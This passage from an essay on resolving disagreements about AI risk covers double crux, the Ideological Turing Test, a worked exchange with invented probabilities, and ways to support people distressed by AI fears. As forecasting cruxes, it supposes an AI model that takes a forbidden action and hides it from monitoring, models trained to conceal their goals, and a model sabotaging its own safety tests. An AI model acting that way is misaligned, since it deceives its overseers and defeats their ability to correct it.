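One of the engineers at the dam expects it to fail because he doubts the tests of the concrete, and the other trusts it because she trusts the tests. If both would change their minds after seeing a new sample from the wall, they can stop discussing the dam in general and arrange to take one. If a bad sample wouldn't worry her because she thinks the dam could hold anyway, the concrete isn't a crux for her and they should keep looking for one.

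Disagreements about AI are harder to resolve because most people's estimates depend on several reasons, so no single answer would overturn them. The best crux in the eight-week collaboration would have closed only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair. So it makes sense to look for questions whose answers would shift both people's estimates, even if neither would change sides. Nobody seems to have tested double crux against ordinary discussion in a controlled experiment.

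In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan proposed the Ideological Turing Test, in which a person tries to pass as a supporter of a view they reject. It adapts Alan Turing's test, in which a machine tries to pass as a human in conversation. In Caplan's version, a sceptic might answer questions about AI risk as a concerned person would, and concerned judges would read those answers mixed with real ones. The sceptic passes if the judges can't tell which answers are the sceptic's.

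It matters that the judges hold the view being described. In the eight-week collaboration, the organisers were the judges, and a judge who was concerned about AI risk might have noticed the argument that the sceptics left out of their version of the concerned case.

In an easier version that needs no judges, two people each restate the other's case until the other accepts the summary as accurate. Costello and colleagues used a similar check in one experiment, asking participants whether the AI had summarised their belief accurately. About 9% of those who reached that question said it had not. A person restating an argument about AI after a tense half-hour will probably make more mistakes than that. Passing either version shows only that someone understands a view, and they may still be right to reject it.

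### A worked exchange

Suppose Maya says there is a 30% chance of an AI disaster, while Tom says 0.1%. They decide to talk by phone and write down the results. The figures are invented.

Maya and Tom first agree on the event and the date. Maya's 30% included disasters that would kill a tenth of humanity but allow it to recover, while Tom's 0.1% was the chance of extinction by 2050. They settle on existential catastrophe by 2100, including a permanent loss of human control, and Maya now says 20% and Tom 0.5%. Her estimate has gone from 300 times his to 40 times his before either has made an argument.

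Next, they separate their estimates from their caution. Each confirms that the number is a best guess, not one chosen to be on the safe side. They then discuss what they would do about the risk. Both support independent safety tests for new AI models, which Tom thinks are cheap enough to be worthwhile even if the risk is 0.5%. Maya also supports a ten-year halt to AI development. Tom doesn't, but says he would if he thought the risk was 20%. So they disagree about the halt because their estimates differ, not because they disagree about how high a risk would justify it.

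They then restate each other's case. Tom says Maya expects companies to build systems more capable than people before anyone can check what those systems are trying to achieve. Maya replies that she also expects competition to keep companies from slowing down after a warning. Tom adds this and she accepts his version. Maya says Tom believes a catastrophe would take many unlikely steps. He agrees, but says he doubts one mainly because he expects AI to improve gradually, so that early failures will be small and companies will learn from them. She restates his case with this included, and he accepts it.

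The restatements suggest that Tom and Maya disagree mainly about whether companies will notice dangerous behaviour in time to correct it. Tom thinks they will, and Maya doubts it. To make this testable, they ask whether independent investigators will report by the end of 2029 that a leading company's AI model took a forbidden action and hid it from the company's monitoring for at least a month. Each writes down how likely they think such a report is and what they would think if one appeared.

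| | Maya | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate now | 20% | 0.5% |
| Chance of a yes | 50% | 10% |
| Estimate after a yes | 28% | 3% |
| Estimate after a no | 12% | 0.22% |

Tom had at first written that a no would leave his estimate at 0.5%. Maya points out that his answers don't fit together. If he has a 10% chance of moving to 3% and a 90% chance of staying at 0.5%, his average future estimate is 0.75%, so he should already believe 0.75%. He decides that a quiet few years would reassure him a little and changes the last figure to 0.22%. Now the average is right:

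0.1 × 3% + 0.9 × 0.22% ≈ 0.5%

They also need to decide how to measure progress. After a yes, the gap between them would look worse, growing from 19.5 percentage points to 25, even though Tom's estimate would have risen sixfold. Maya's odds of a catastrophe are now about 50 times his, and that ratio would fall to about 13. After a no, the gap would shrink to about 12 percentage points, but the ratio of their odds would rise to about 62. Percentage points give more weight to Maya's changes of mind and odds give more weight to Tom's, so they write down both.

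Finally, they record what would settle the question and what else would change their minds. They agree that behaviour in a test designed to provoke it won't count, so that neither can first raise this objection in 2029. Maya would go down to 10% if researchers found a way to read an AI model's goals that worked even on models trained to hide them. Tom would go up to 2% if a company kept selling a model after learning that the model had sabotaged its own safety tests. A written record is useful because people, including some participants in the eight-week study, are bad at predicting what will persuade them.

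### Raising temperament without ending the conversation

Maya and Tom can also ask whether temperament has affected their estimates. This is fair if they both answer the same questions about themselves:

- Has your estimate ever changed when you had learned nothing new about AI?
- Do you worry more or less than most people about illness, money or travel, and have you usually been right?
- Which answer about AI would you like to be true, and what would changing your mind cost you?
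- Which arguments about AI have you avoided reading?

They write their answers before comparing them. Maya says her estimate rises when she has slept badly. Tom admits that he once put off seeing a doctor about a symptom for months, and that he has never finished a book about AI risk. Each then decides whether to correct their estimate. Suppose Maya lowers her log-odds by 0.4, the effect that the earlier illustration gave to being one standard deviation more anxious than average. Her estimate would fall from 20% to about 14%. If Tom raised his log-odds by the same amount, his estimate would go from 0.5% to about 0.7%. Maya's odds would still be about 22 times Tom's, so they have good reason to return to the crux.

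People often fail to see their own biases, so these answers are only a start. A friend who knows both of them might answer the second question more accurately than they can. Nobody seems to have tested whether such questions improve estimates or conversations about AI.

Suppose Tom had instead told Maya, "You're just anxious." She could deny it, but he might take her denial as another symptom. She could say that he is the one in denial, but then they would be discussing each other's character instead of AI. Tom's remark also fails the basic conditions for a fair psychological challenge, since his only evidence of her anxiety is the estimate he wants to dismiss. The word "just" is also on the list of words that make a speaker sound less receptive.

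If Tom suspects that anxiety is affecting Maya's judgement, he could say that their feelings about danger might be influencing both their estimates, and that his own might be too low as a result. Maya can agree, disagree or ask what he means, and they can still go on talking about AI.

### When someone is in distress

Some people who talk about AI risk are suffering because of it, like the laboratory staff who sought counselling. They need support whether or not their estimates of the risk are accurate.

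*Artificial intelligence anxiety* (Jo, 2026), a review for psychiatrists, describes fear of AI as a response to stress rather than a separate mental illness. Jo advises clinicians to find out whether a patient's fear is realistic or out of proportion to the threat. That is difficult when the patient fears extinction, because experts disagree widely about how large the threat is. The effects on a person's life are a better guide. Jo lists poor sleep, worse performance at work or in education, withdrawal from other people, and suicidal thoughts. People can have these problems or be free of them whether their p(doom) is 1% or 50%.

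A friend who notices these signs should stop arguing. The friend can ask how the person is sleeping and coping, offer company, and help them find a doctor or therapist. If the person mentions suicide, the friend should ask about it directly, stay with them, and contact a crisis line or emergency services.

Less urgent distress may ease with ordinary changes. Jo suggests choosing a few reliable sources of AI news, limiting time on them and not checking them before bed. Exercise, time outdoors and time with other people may also help. Jo warns that some vulnerable people turn to chatbots for comfort and then withdraw further from friends, family or treatment.

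Therapy is another option, but some methods are easier to keep separate from the argument about AI risk. Cognitive behavioural therapy helps people examine frightening thoughts and consider more balanced ones. This may work well for someone who is certain that AI will take their job, but if the fear is extinction, the therapist and patient could end up debating how likely it is. Acceptance and commitment therapy avoids this problem because it helps people do what matters to them while the danger remains uncertain. Researchers have run few trials of any treatment for AI anxiety, so there is little evidence about which works best.

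Support for a frightened friend should not depend on the friend changing their mind about AI risk. A sceptic who tells the friend that they would feel better if they lowered their estimate of the risk is still trying to win the argument. A concerned person does something similar by treating the friend's panic as proof that the friend has finally understood the danger. If the friend later wants to discuss AI again, both should respond to what the friend says and not dismiss it because of the earlier panic.
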